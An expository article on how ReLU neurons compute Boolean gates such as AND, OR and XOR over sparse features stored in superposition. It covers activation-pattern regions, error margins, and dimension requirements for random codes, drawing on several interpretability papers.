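# ReLU neurons as Boolean gates over sparse features

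## Sparse features, ReLU neurons and activation patterns

A Boolean gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. An AND gate returns 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate returns 1 when at least one of them is. Many artificial neural networks use very large numbers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which algorithms trained networks run, study how a layer of ReLUs can compute Boolean gates, and how it can compute many more gates than it has ReLUs.

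A layer takes in a vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of constants $b$ (the biases) and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result:

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

Each row of $W$ and the corresponding entry of $b$ define one neuron. The neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, before the ReLU is applied. The neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise, so a negative bias sets a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed.

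A feature is a property of the input that is present (1) or absent (0), for instance that a text is in French. A satisfying general definition is harder to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and leaned towards "whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own", which they admitted is slightly circular. The mathematical constructions avoid the problem by taking the features $f_1,\dots,f_m$ as given. Each feature $f_k$ has a feature direction $\phi_k$, the vector it adds to the activations when it is active, so the activations are the sum $x=\sum_k f_k\phi_k$. The features are sparse, meaning that at most $s$ of them are active on any allowed input, with $s$ far smaller than $m$.

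If the vector has $d$ dimensions and $m$ is no larger than $d$, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. If $m$ is larger than $d$, some directions must overlap. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through a case small enough to do by hand. Put three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. To recover feature 1, choose a read-off vector $r$, meaning a set of weights for a linear sum over the activations, and compute

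$$r\cdot x=(r\cdot\phi_1)\,f_1+\sum_{j\neq 1}(r\cdot\phi_j)\,f_j .$$

The sum on the right is interference: the contribution of other active features to a number that should reflect feature 1 only.

Suppose each feature's read-off vector is its own direction. With only feature 1 active, the three read-offs are $1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12$, and applying a ReLU to each gives the correct values, $1,0,0$. With features 1 and 2 active, the read-offs are $\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-1$, so the ReLU still picks the correct pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the stored vector is zero, the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

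So the scheme works as long as few features are active together, and training produces such schemes on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The ReLU makes the difference because it removes negative interference, and with a negative bias it also removes small positive interference. Higher dimensions can hold far more features than the plane can, because the number of directions that overlap pairwise by less than a small fixed amount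 grows exponentially with $d$.

### Storing features and computing new ones

Everything so far only gets back out what went in. An AND of two features is a new value, and no linear read-off of the stored features supplies it accurately. Take any weighted sum plus a constant, call it $g$, and evaluate it on the four combinations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ with all other features absent. Because $g$ is a sum,

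$$g(0,0)+g(1,1)=g(1,0)+g(0,1).$$

Any linear function $g$ of two Boolean features, with or without a constant term, satisfies $g(0,0)+g(1,1)=g(0,1)+g(1,0)$. For AND, the left side is $0+1$ and the right side is $0+0$. The errors of $g$ on the four inputs must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is $\tfrac14$ or more. The function $\tfrac12(f_1+f_2)-\tfrac14$ is wrong by exactly $\tfrac14$ on every input, so getting a smaller maximum error requires a nonlinearity.

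Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features with a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse features than the layer has neurons, by sharing the neurons among them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse signed features. The obvious circuit uses two ReLUs per feature, one for each sign, but their network had fewer neurons than features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of such computation around the task of making the AND of every pair of features readable from a single layer.

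### Activation patterns

The ReLU is the only nonlinear step in a layer, and it just switches neurons on and off. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and off for that input.

An example with two neurons shows how activation patterns divide up the inputs. Each input is a point in the plane whose coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are the values of two features. Neuron A has pre-activation $x_1+x_2-1.5$ and neuron B has $x_1-x_2-0.5$. Each neuron changes state along a straight line, and the two lines cross at $(1,\,0.5)$, dividing the plane into four regions.

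| A | B | Region | Output of the layer (A, B) | Feature combinations inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $x_1+x_2\le 1.5$, $x_1-x_2\le 0.5$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ |
| off | on | $x_1+x_2\le 1.5$, $x_1-x_2>0.5$ | $(0,\ x_1-x_2-0.5)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| on | off | $x_1+x_2>1.5$, $x_1-x_2\le 0.5$ | $(x_1+x_2-1.5,\ 0)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| on | on | $x_1+x_2>1.5$, $x_1-x_2>0.5$ | $(x_1+x_2-1.5,\ x_1-x_2-0.5)$ | none |

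In general, each neuron's state corresponds to one linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that share a pattern fill an intersection of half-spaces. This region is a convex polytope, which means it has flat faces and contains the straight segment between any two of its points, though it may extend to infinity. The set of active neurons is fixed inside the region, so the layer is affine there (a linear map plus a constant). The regions are still convex in deeper networks because, as *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) explains, each later pre-activation is again a linear function of the input once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed.

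Some activation patterns never occur. If neuron B's pre-activation is changed to $x_1+x_2-0.5$, the two lines become parallel and any input that turns A on also turns B on, so no input produces the pattern "A on, B off". *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) makes the same observation about its own toy network.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that feature directions alone leave out what the nonlinearity does, which is a reason to ask which feature combinations fall in which region. In a purely linear network, scaling a layer's activations leaves the predicted class unchanged. In a ReLU network, the same scaling can push later neurons across their thresholds. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, their image classifier called it a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps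 its meaning only within some range, and the regions describe where the network's response changes. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions.

Present-or-absent features make this more manageable, because only the allowed feature combinations matter, and each is a single point with a single activation pattern. If all four combinations of two features share a pattern, the layer is affine across them, so the earlier bound applies and no linear read-off of its neurons can give the AND of the two features with an error below $\tfrac14$. A more accurate gate needs at least one neuron to change state among the four combinations. In the table, neuron A is on for $(1,1)$ and off for the other three, and twice its output is exactly the AND.

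Each region is convex, so no ReLU network can put $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in one region and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in a different one. Both pairs have the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which would have to lie in both regions.

### Separable features and features with a margin

It remains to say when a layer has made a value available. Hänni and colleagues distinguish a weak standard from a strong one.

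The weak standard is linear separability. A feature $f$ is linearly separable in the activations $a(x)$ if there is a read-off vector $r$ for which $r\cdot a(x)$ is larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it. The size of the gap does not matter.

The strong standard is ε-linear representation. Here one read-off vector, with a constant allowed, has to satisfy

$$|\,r\cdot a(x)-f(x)\,|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every allowed input } x .$$

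If $\varepsilon$ is at most $\tfrac12$, thresholding the read-off at $\tfrac12$ recovers the feature without error. The read-off values for "absent" and "present" differ by at least $1-2\varepsilon$, and this gap is called the margin.

The three directions at 120° show how the achievable $\varepsilon$ depends on sparsity. If at most one feature is active at a time, the best read-off for feature 1 is $\tfrac23\phi_1$ plus the constant $\tfrac16$, with a worst error of $\tfrac16$. If two may be active, the best constant is $\tfrac13$ and the worst error doubles to $\tfrac13$. If all three may be active, the full and empty inputs give the same vector, so the error is at least $\tfrac12$ and there is no margin.

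Elhage and colleagues used a looser criterion, applying a ReLU after the read-off and averaging the error over inputs. By that measure, the three directions work perfectly when only one feature is active at a time. Hänni and colleagues require the read-off to be linear and to work on every input. Linearity is useful in practice because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can use a linearly readable value directly.

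They require a margin because, they argue, features that are merely linearly separable do not compose. They state that for some inputs and some pair of linearly separable features, no further ReLU layer makes the AND linearly separable, and likewise for OR. The proof sketch takes all points of the square $[-1,1]^2$ as inputs, with $f_1$ present when $x_1>0$ and $f_2$ present when $x_2>0$. Each feature is linearly separable. But for any ReLU layer followed by a read-off, there is a finite $K$ such that moving the input by a distance $\delta$ changes the read-off by at most $K\delta$. The AND is true at $(\delta,\tfrac12)$ and false at $(-\delta,\tfrac12)$. Since these points are only $2\delta$ apart, the difference between their read-offs shrinks as $\delta$ does.

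This rules out a margin, in that no ReLU layer can give the AND an ε-linear representation with $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac12$. It does not rule out separability, which requires no margin, and the AND in the printed example is separable with the two neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. On the square, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)+1$, which exceeds 1 exactly when both coordinates are positive. Shi and colleagues repeat the stronger claim in their survey.

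With a small change to the example, the theorem holds. Let $f_2$ be present when $x_2\ge 0$, and leave $f_1$ as it was. The AND is false at $P=(0,\tfrac12)$ and true at $Q=(\tfrac12,0)$. It becomes true if $P$ moves slightly to the right, and false if $Q$ moves slightly down. A separating read-off must therefore be larger at the shifted $P$ than at the shifted $Q$, however small the shifts. Because ReLU networks are continuous, the read-off at $P$ must then be at least as large as at $Q$. But separability requires it to be smaller at $P$ than at $Q$. This argument doesn't depend on the number of layers, so adding more would not help.

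Which feature includes the boundary line is unlikely to matter in a trained network, but the steepness bound is useful. If two inputs with different AND values lie a distance $\gamma$ apart, a layer that gives the AND an ε-linear representation needs a steepness of at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\gamma$, so the weights have to grow as the margin in the input shrinks. Exact sums of present-or-absent features form a finite set of points, and a separable feature on a finite set always has some margin. The size of that margin relative to the interference is therefore what matters.

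Gates compose when there is a margin. Suppose the read-offs of two features are each accurate to within $\varepsilon$. A neuron that adds the two read-offs and subtracts 1 has a pre-activation within $2\varepsilon$ of $f_1+f_2-1$. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the neuron's output is within $2\varepsilon$ of the AND. The error bound therefore doubles with each layer of gates. Starting from $0.05$, it reaches $0.8$ after four layers, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1. This is why Hänni and colleagues put error-correcting layers between the layers of gates in their deep networks.

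## One neuron per gate: AND, OR and other functions read from overlapping directions

The simplest way to build a gate is to give it a neuron of its own. Suppose first that the neuron receives the feature values directly, as exact zeros and ones. With weight 1 on $f_1$, weight 1 on $f_2$ and bias $-1$, it computes AND, because $f_1+f_2-1$ is positive only when both features are active. Other two-input gates need only small changes.

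| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_1+f_2-1$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$ | $f_1$ AND NOT $f_2$: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2)$ | OR: $f_1+f_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$ | XOR: $f_1+f_2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of the two features is active. The formulas for OR and XOR use the sum $f_1+f_2$ as well as the neuron's output, so the sum must reach the read-off without passing through the neuron. In a network that adds each layer's input to its output, as transformers do, the features are still available after the layer. Without such a route, one neuron is still enough for OR, because $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-f_1-f_2)$ has the right value in all four rows.

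A single neuron can't compute XOR. Even after rescaling and shifting, its output either never decreases or never increases as $w_1f_1+w_2f_2$ grows. For XOR, $w_1$ and $w_2$ would therefore both have to be larger than 0 and $w_1+w_2$, or both smaller. This is impossible, because the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either, and the sum of two negative numbers is smaller than either. XOR therefore takes two neurons, for instance $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$.

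Each of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs is a weighted sum of the constant 1, $f_1$, $f_2$ and their AND, because four weights can match the function's values on the four input combinations. A layer that provides an accurate AND alongside the original features therefore also provides every other two-input gate. Hänni and colleagues use the same idea for small circuits with more inputs, writing the circuits' outputs as weighted sums of ANDs of various sizes.

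The weights in such sums can get large. For example, parity extends XOR to $r$ features and is 1 when an odd number of them are active. In its formula, the AND of every group of $j$ features has weight $(-2)^{j-1}$, and the absolute values of these weights add up to $(3^r-1)/2$. That is 4 for two features, 13 for three and 29,524 for ten. If each AND may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the bound on the error in parity is $\varepsilon(3^r-1)/2$, so the method is attractive only for functions of a few inputs.

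### Counting gates

A neuron can also test whether at least $n$ features in some set are active. Each feature in the set has weight 1, and the bias is $-(n-1)$. When $N$ of the features are active, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(N-n+1)$, which is 0 if $N < n$ and 1 if $N = n$. If the set has only $n$ members, this is an AND of $n$ features. If it has more, the output can exceed 1. For example, with $n=3$ and a set of five, the output is 2 when four features are active and 3 when all five are.

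Subtracting a second neuron fixes this. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(N-n+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(N-n)$ is 1 whenever $N$ is at least $n$, because above that point both terms grow at the same rate. For example, the majority of three features is $\mathrm{ReLU}(N-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(N-2)$.

Functions that depend only on $N$ are cheap in general. Parity, which needed ANDs of every size above, is also

$$N-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(N-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(N-2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(N-3)+\dots,$$

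a zigzag that alternates between 0 and 1 at the whole numbers. For $r$ features it needs $r-1$ neurons on top of the linear sum. So a large sum of ANDs doesn't mean that a function is hard for ReLUs, only that ANDs are a poor set of building blocks for it.

### The same neuron with overlapping inputs

Now let the neuron read features in superposition. It no longer receives $f_1$ and $f_2$ separately, only the activation vector $x=\sum_k f_k\phi_k$. The natural choice of weights for an AND is the sum of the two feature directions. If these have length 1, the neuron's weighted input is

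$$(\phi_1+\phi_2)\cdot x=(f_1+f_2)(1+\phi_1\cdot\phi_2)+\sum_{j\ge 3} f_j\,(\phi_1+\phi_2)\cdot\phi_j .$$

The term $\phi_1\cdot\phi_2$ is the overlap between the gate's own two features, which slightly rescales the true sum. The sum on the right is the interference. If $e$ is the total deviation from $f_1+f_2$, the pre-activation is $f_1+f_2+e$ plus the bias.

Sometimes the interference is harmless. In the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart, doubling the weights gives exactly $f_1+f_2-2f_3$. With bias $-1$, a neuron with this input is on when features 1 and 2 are active and off for every other combination of at most two features, since feature 3 only lowers the input. When at most two features are active, three such neurons, one for each pair, compute all three pairwise ANDs exactly from a two-dimensional vector.

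With many directions in general position, interference is positive about as often as it is negative. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have dot products of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, with random signs, so $s$ active features add interference of about $\sqrt{s/d}$ to the read-off of one feature and $\sqrt{2s/d}$ to the sum of two read-offs. With ten active features and 1,000 dimensions, the interference in the sum is about 0.14.

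### Where to put the threshold

A bias of $-1$ works for AND on clean inputs, but it leaves no margin for interference when only one of the two features is active. The pre-activation is then $1-1+e=e$, where $e$ is the interference, so the neuron is on whenever $e$ is positive, which is the case for about half of such inputs. More dimensions make this false output smaller but not less frequent.

A bias of $-\tfrac32$ puts the threshold midway between the sums 1 and 2. The pre-activation is $-\tfrac12+e$ with one feature active and $\tfrac12+e$ with both, so the neuron is correctly off in the first case and on in the second as long as $|e|<\tfrac12$.

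| Active features of the pair | Bias $-1$: pre-activation | Output | Bias $-\tfrac32$: pre-activation | Twice the output, if $\lvert e\rvert<\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $-1+e$ | 0, if $e<1$ | $-\tfrac32+e$ | 0 |
| one | $e$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(e)$ | $-\tfrac12+e$ | 0 |
| both | $1+e$ | $1+e$, if $e>-1$ | $\tfrac12+e$ | $1+2e$ |

Without interference, the neuron outputs only $\tfrac12$ when the AND is true, so its output must be doubled, which also doubles the interference. The larger negative bias therefore gives exact zeros for false gates but twice the error on true ones. This is usually worthwhile for sparse features. Among a million features with ten active, 45 pairs have both features active and nearly ten million have exactly one. With a bias of $-1$, anything that adds up many gate outputs would also add up millions of small nonzero outputs from false gates.

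$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ exceeds $\tfrac12$ exactly when $z$ exceeds $\tfrac32$, so thresholding the output of a neuron with bias $-1$ at $\tfrac12$ gives the same result as checking whether a neuron with bias $-\tfrac32$ has positive output. The bias determines whether the threshold at $\tfrac32$ is applied in this layer or left for the next one.

The threshold also doesn't have to be exactly $\tfrac32$. With bias $-\theta$ for some $\theta$ between 1 and 2, a half-satisfied gate has margin $\theta-1$ and a satisfied one has margin $2-\theta$. Half-satisfied gates far outnumber satisfied ones, so some of them will have unusually large interference. This suggests raising $\theta$ above $\tfrac32$, by an amount that depends on how large the worst interference gets.

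### A random code with one threshold unit per gate

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a model simple enough to solve to calculate how many dimensions the stored vector needs for every gate to be correct. They draw each feature direction at random, with $d$ independent Gaussian (normally distributed) entries of variance $1/d$, so its length is close to 1. They pick exactly $s$ of the $m$ features at random, independently of the directions, and add those features' directions to get the stored vector $x$. Every pair of features has its own output unit, which returns 1 if $(\phi_i+\phi_j)\cdot x>\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

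These are threshold units, but a ReLU neuron with the same weights and bias $-\theta$ is on exactly when the threshold unit returns 1, so the results also determine when a layer of AND neurons has the correct activation pattern.

Only the stored vector is in superposition here. A million features form 499,999,500,000 pairs and need as many output units, which $d$ does not include. Li and colleagues ask how narrow the vector can be before the gates that read it start to fail, which is a separate problem from computing many gates with few neurons.

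What makes the model solvable is that all the gates use the same ingredients. Call $R_i=\phi_i\cdot x$ the read of feature $i$. The score of the gate for features $i$ and $j$ is $R_i+R_j$, so half a trillion scores come from a million reads. The joint distribution of the reads has an exact form:

$$R_i=H+\sigma\,(Z_i-\bar Z)\ \text{ if } i \text{ is active},\qquad R_j=\sigma W_j\ \text{ if } j \text{ is inactive}.$$

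Here $H=\lVert x\rVert^2/s$ is close to 1, $\sigma=\sqrt{sH/d}$ is the size of the interference, the $Z_i$ and $W_j$ are independent standard normal variables, and $\bar Z$ is the average of the $Z_i$.

The derivation holds $x$ fixed. An inactive direction is independent of $x$, so its dot product with $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d=\sigma$. The active directions sum to $x$, so each equals $x/s$ plus a random remainder, and the remainders sum to zero. In each active read, $x/s$ contributes $H$ and the remainder contributes the centred term $Z_i-\bar Z$. Active reads therefore scatter around 1 and inactive reads around 0, both by about $\sqrt{s/d}$.

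### Counting errors and forbidding them

Li and colleagues set two standards for such a layer. Let $X$ be the number of wrong outputs once the directions and the active features have been drawn. The first standard is that the expected value of $X$ goes to 0 as $s$ and $m/s$ grow. The second, reliability, is that the probability that every output is correct goes to 1. The first implies the second, because the probability of at least one error is at most the expected number of errors. The converse can fail when errors are rare but come in huge batches, as they do here.

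To see where the dimensions go, take the threshold $\tfrac32$ and the half-satisfied gates, which are the ones that fail first. There are $s(m-s)$ of them. Each has one active and one inactive feature, a score near 1 and a margin of $\tfrac12$. Li and colleagues write

$$\lambda_1=\sqrt{2\log s},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{2\log(m-s)}$$

(with natural logarithms), which are to leading order the largest values among $s$ and among $m-s$ independent standard normal variables.

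The expected count is the sum of the gates' error probabilities, so it would be the same if the interference were independent across gates. The interference in one gate's score has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the largest of $s(m-s)$ such independent values is about $\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2}$. Setting this equal to $\tfrac12$, with $\sigma=\sqrt{s/d}$, gives $d=8s(\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2)$.

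Reliability depends on the actual scores. The highest score among half-satisfied gates is the highest active read plus the highest inactive read, which exceeds 1 by about $\sigma(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)$. Setting this excess equal to $\tfrac12$ gives $d=4s(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$, which is smaller than the other figure unless $\lambda_1=\lambda_0$, when the two are equal.

The title's two geometries appear when each half-satisfied gate is plotted as a point whose coordinates are the deviations of its active and inactive reads, in units of $\sigma$. Independent gates would fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2}$ (a ball for gates with more inputs). The real gates share their reads, so their points form a grid inside a rectangle, or box, that extends to $\lambda_1$ along one axis and $\lambda_0$ along the other. A gate fails if its point lies beyond the diagonal line where the two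 deviations add up to $1/(2\sigma)$. The rectangle's corner touches the edge of the disc, but the disc extends further towards the line. Adding dimensions moves the line outwards, and it clears the rectangle before it clears the disc.

A numerical example helps explain the bulge. Suppose $s=10$, $m=1{,}000{,}000$ and $d=2{,}560$, so that $\sigma$ is $\tfrac1{16}$ and the margin of $\tfrac12$ is $8\sigma$. The most likely way for a particular gate to fail is for both of its reads to be about $4\sigma$ too high. Among a million inactive features, there are always about 30 such reads. Among ten active features, one occurs in only about one draw in 3,000, if the reads are treated as independent normal variables. When it does occur, that active feature forms a wrong AND with each of the 30 or so inactive ones. Such draws therefore add considerably to the average number of errors but almost nothing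 to the chance of seeing any error.

The gap therefore depends on how much the gates share. If no two gates share a feature, meeting either standard takes the same width. Li and colleagues also consider the case where each active feature has its own private set of inactive partners, and find that sharing starts to help reliability only once each of them has more partners than there are active features.

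### Four widths for pairwise AND

Moving the threshold reduces both widths. For reliability, a half-satisfied gate needs $\theta-1$ to be at least $\sigma(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)$. A satisfied gate fails if its two active reads are too low together, so it needs $2-\theta$ to be at least $2\sigma\lambda_1$. The two margins always add up to 1. Adding the requirements gives $\sigma(3\lambda_1+\lambda_0)=1$, or $d=s(3\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$, and leaving both kinds of gate the same slack gives

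$$\theta=\tfrac32+\tfrac12\,\sigma(\lambda_0-\lambda_1).$$

The same balancing works for the expected count, with the radii of the discs in place of the sides of the rectangles. That makes four cases in total, and the last column gives the values of the full formulas for ten active features out of a million.

| Standard | Threshold $\theta$ | Dimensions needed, to leading order | When $\log s$ is small beside $\log m$ | $s=10$, $m=10^6$ |
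|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish | $\tfrac32$ | $8s(\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2)$ | $16\,s\log m$ | 2,580 |
| All outputs correct | $\tfrac32$ | $4s(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$ | $8\,s\log m$ | 2,190 |
| Expected errors vanish | best | $2s\left(\sqrt2\,\lambda_1+\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2}\right)^2$ | $4\,s\log m$ | 1,520 |
| All outputs correct | best | $s(3\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$ | $2\,s\log m$ | 1,370 |

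At this size, the full formulas give the hardest standard 1.9 times the width of the easiest, whereas the constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 alone would give eight times. The shortcut $2\,s\log m$ gives only 276 dimensions where the full formula gives 1,370, because $\lambda_1$ is 2.1 and $\lambda_0$ is 5.3, so $3\lambda_1$ is too large to ignore. At the opposite extreme, where $\log m$ and $\log s$ are about equal, all four widths come to $32\,s\log s$.

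The full formulas are also only leading-order approximations for large numbers, and ten is small. The largest of ten normal variables is usually well below 2.1. Li and colleagues correct for this by replacing $\lambda_1$ with the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/s$, and $\lambda_0$ with the value it exceeds with probability $1/(m-s)$. The two reliability widths then fall to about 1,460 and 740. These widths aren't suitable as design targets, though, because they fall inside the transition from failure to success.

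The shift in the threshold is easier to trust than the exact widths. At 1,370 dimensions, the formula gives $\theta = 1.63$, which leaves a margin of 0.63 for a half-satisfied gate and 0.37 for a satisfied one. Shifting the threshold to this one value for all gates requires no extra neurons and reduces the width by more than a third.

Li and colleagues prove that no weights and threshold shared by all gates can improve on the reliability width to leading order, even ones chosen after seeing the reads. They prove a stronger result for the expected count, where giving each gate its own weights, adapted to the directions of its features, doesn't help either. Whether such adapted gates could improve on the reliability width is an open problem.

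### OR, majority and larger ANDs

The method extends to any gate that returns 1 when at least $t$ of its $r$ inputs are active. Only two kinds of case matter, those with $t-1$ and those with $t$ active inputs, since every other case has a much larger margin. With the best threshold, reliability needs

$$d=s\big((2t-1)\lambda_1+(2r-2t+1)\lambda_0\big)^2 .$$

The AND of two features has $t=r=2$, which gives the formula in the table. The widths below are in units of $s\log m$, in the limit where $\log s$ is small compared with $\log m$. "Recovery" means reading out single features.

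| Gate | All correct, best $\theta$ | All correct, midpoint $\theta$ | Expected errors vanish, best $\theta$ | Expected errors vanish, midpoint $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| AND of 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| OR of 2 | 18 | 32 | 23.3 | 32 |
| Majority of 3 | 18 | 32 | 35.0 | 48 |
| Recovery | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

By the first column, OR needs nine times as many dimensions as AND. The difference arises because the features are sparse. When OR should be false, both of its features are inactive, and with so many inactive features to choose from, the two highest inactive reads are both extreme. The false AND most likely to make its neuron fire has only one inactive feature. For ten active features out of a million, the full formulas give a smaller gap, with about 3,210 dimensions for OR and 1,370 for AND. By the same calculation, the neuron for $f_1$ AND NOT $f_2$, with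 weights 1 and $-1$, needs the same width as OR.

A network could avoid this extra width by reading out the single features first, which needs only $s(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$ dimensions, or about 550 in the example. One threshold unit per feature would turn the noisy reads into clean zeros and ones, making all the gates in the truth table at the start of this section exact. This adds a layer of a million units, which is few compared with half a trillion gates. Direct gates need more width because they add the noisy reads before thresholding them. For pairwise AND, the ratio of the direct width to the single-feature width is 4 when $s$ and $m$ have similar logarithms, and it falls to 1 as $m$ grows. AND therefore needs the larger width only when it is computed in a single layer.

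The dependence on $s\log m$ also belongs to the random linear code. Li and colleagues describe a different code with only $2s$ numbers, from which one threshold unit per pair still reads every AND. Number the features from 1 to $m$ and store the coefficients of the polynomial

$$p(y)=\prod_{l\ \text{active}}(y-l)^2 .$$

At a whole number $i$ the polynomial is 0 if feature $i$ is active and at least 1 if it isn't, so features $i$ and $j$ are both active exactly when $p(i)+p(j)<\tfrac12$. Since $p(i)$ is a weighted sum of the coefficients, this is a threshold test. With ten active features out of a million, 20 numbers are enough, but some of them can be as large as $10^{120}$ and the test depends on a difference of less than 1, so no real network could use this construction. It still shows that a lower bound on width means little without a limit on precision, and that an unexpectedly narrow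 layer doesn't prove any particular mechanism.

### Simulations, and what counts as correct

Only the most extreme reads determine whether a layer is correct, so Li and colleagues could simulate layers far too large to build. For each setting, they drew $H$, the active reads, and the few highest and lowest inactive reads from the exact distribution 4,096 times. At small sizes, such as 40 features in 100 dimensions, the simulated distributions agreed with those from layers built in full.

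One run had 1,024 active features out of $1{,}024^4$ (about a trillion) and 369,072 dimensions, which is 1.35 times the finite-size estimate for the best threshold. All outputs were correct in 3,984 of the 4,096 draws with the threshold from the formula for $\theta$, and in 3,912 with the threshold that is best for the expected count. With the threshold at $\tfrac32$, which looks natural from the truth table but is slightly too low at this width, all outputs were correct in only 2 draws.

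Layers of two-input ANDs, three-input ANDs, two-input ORs and majorities of three all went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding near their predicted widths. At 0.9 times the predicted width, at most 3.8% of draws were fully correct, and at 1.2 times, between 83% and 98% were. At the predicted width, the AND layer succeeded in only about 15% of draws. According to a refinement of the theory near the threshold, 99% success requires 1.54 times the predicted width for 1,024 active features and 2.2 times for 64, so small layers need proportionally more extra width.

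The two standards also gave different results in an unrealistically large setting, with $1{,}024^{64}$ features, the threshold at $\tfrac32$ and 1.5 times the estimated width. All 4,096 draws were free of errors, but the exact expected number of errors was about $2.8\times10^{19}$. That expectation comes entirely from draws too rare to appear in the sample, so averaging the observed errors would have given an estimate of zero.

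These experiments test the theory's approximations but can't test its assumptions, because the simulated directions are random Gaussian vectors. Li and colleagues show that, for the threshold at $\tfrac32$, the expected-count width stays the same for other random entries, such as $\pm1$. It is unknown whether the reliability width does too, and there is no result on either width for directions that a network has learned.

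A real activation vector also contains active directions that a given set of gates doesn't read, and these add interference. If the gates' own features are only a quarter of the active directions and the rest are independent and random, all the required widths quadruple. Gates reading from ten active features then need about 5,500 dimensions instead of 1,370.

The requirement on $d$ also depends heavily on what "correct" means. The loosest standard is a small fraction of wrong outputs. This only requires $d$ to be large compared with $s$ and does not depend on $m$, because nearly all gates have two inactive features and are easy to get right. A layer can meet this standard and still make mistakes on most inputs. In the run with 1,024 active features, a layer at exactly the estimated width had at least one wrong output in 85% of draws and 427 wrong outputs on average, yet the expected fraction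 of wrong outputs was $7\times10^{-22}$.

An ε-linear representation has to hold on every allowed input, whereas reliability in the sense of Li and colleagues concerns a random set of active features. Someone who knows the directions can instead choose the $s-1$ features that lean most towards $\phi_1+\phi_2$. Their interference then adds up instead of cancelling, so it grows in proportion to $s$ rather than $\sqrt s$. For the threshold at $\tfrac32$, correctness on every input therefore takes on the order of $s^2\log m$ dimensions, and a width that is ample for typical inputs can be far too small to guarantee correctness on all of them.

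Finally, suppose the layer writes each true AND into a new vector along its own random direction. Ten active features make 45 active pairs, so that vector has to hold 45 active items out of 499,999,500,000. The corresponding formula of Li and colleagues, with the threshold at the midpoint and the expected count as the standard, gives roughly 9,700 dimensions, several times the width of the input. The layer in between still needs a separate neuron for every possible pair unless the gates share neurons.

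## All pairwise ANDs from neurons wired to random subsets of features

Giving every pair of features its own neuron is wasteful when features are sparse. If four of 1,000 features are active, only 6 of the 499,500 pairs have both features active, and the neurons for all other pairs output zero. Hänni and colleagues use fewer neurons by connecting each one to many features and reading each AND from a group of neurons.

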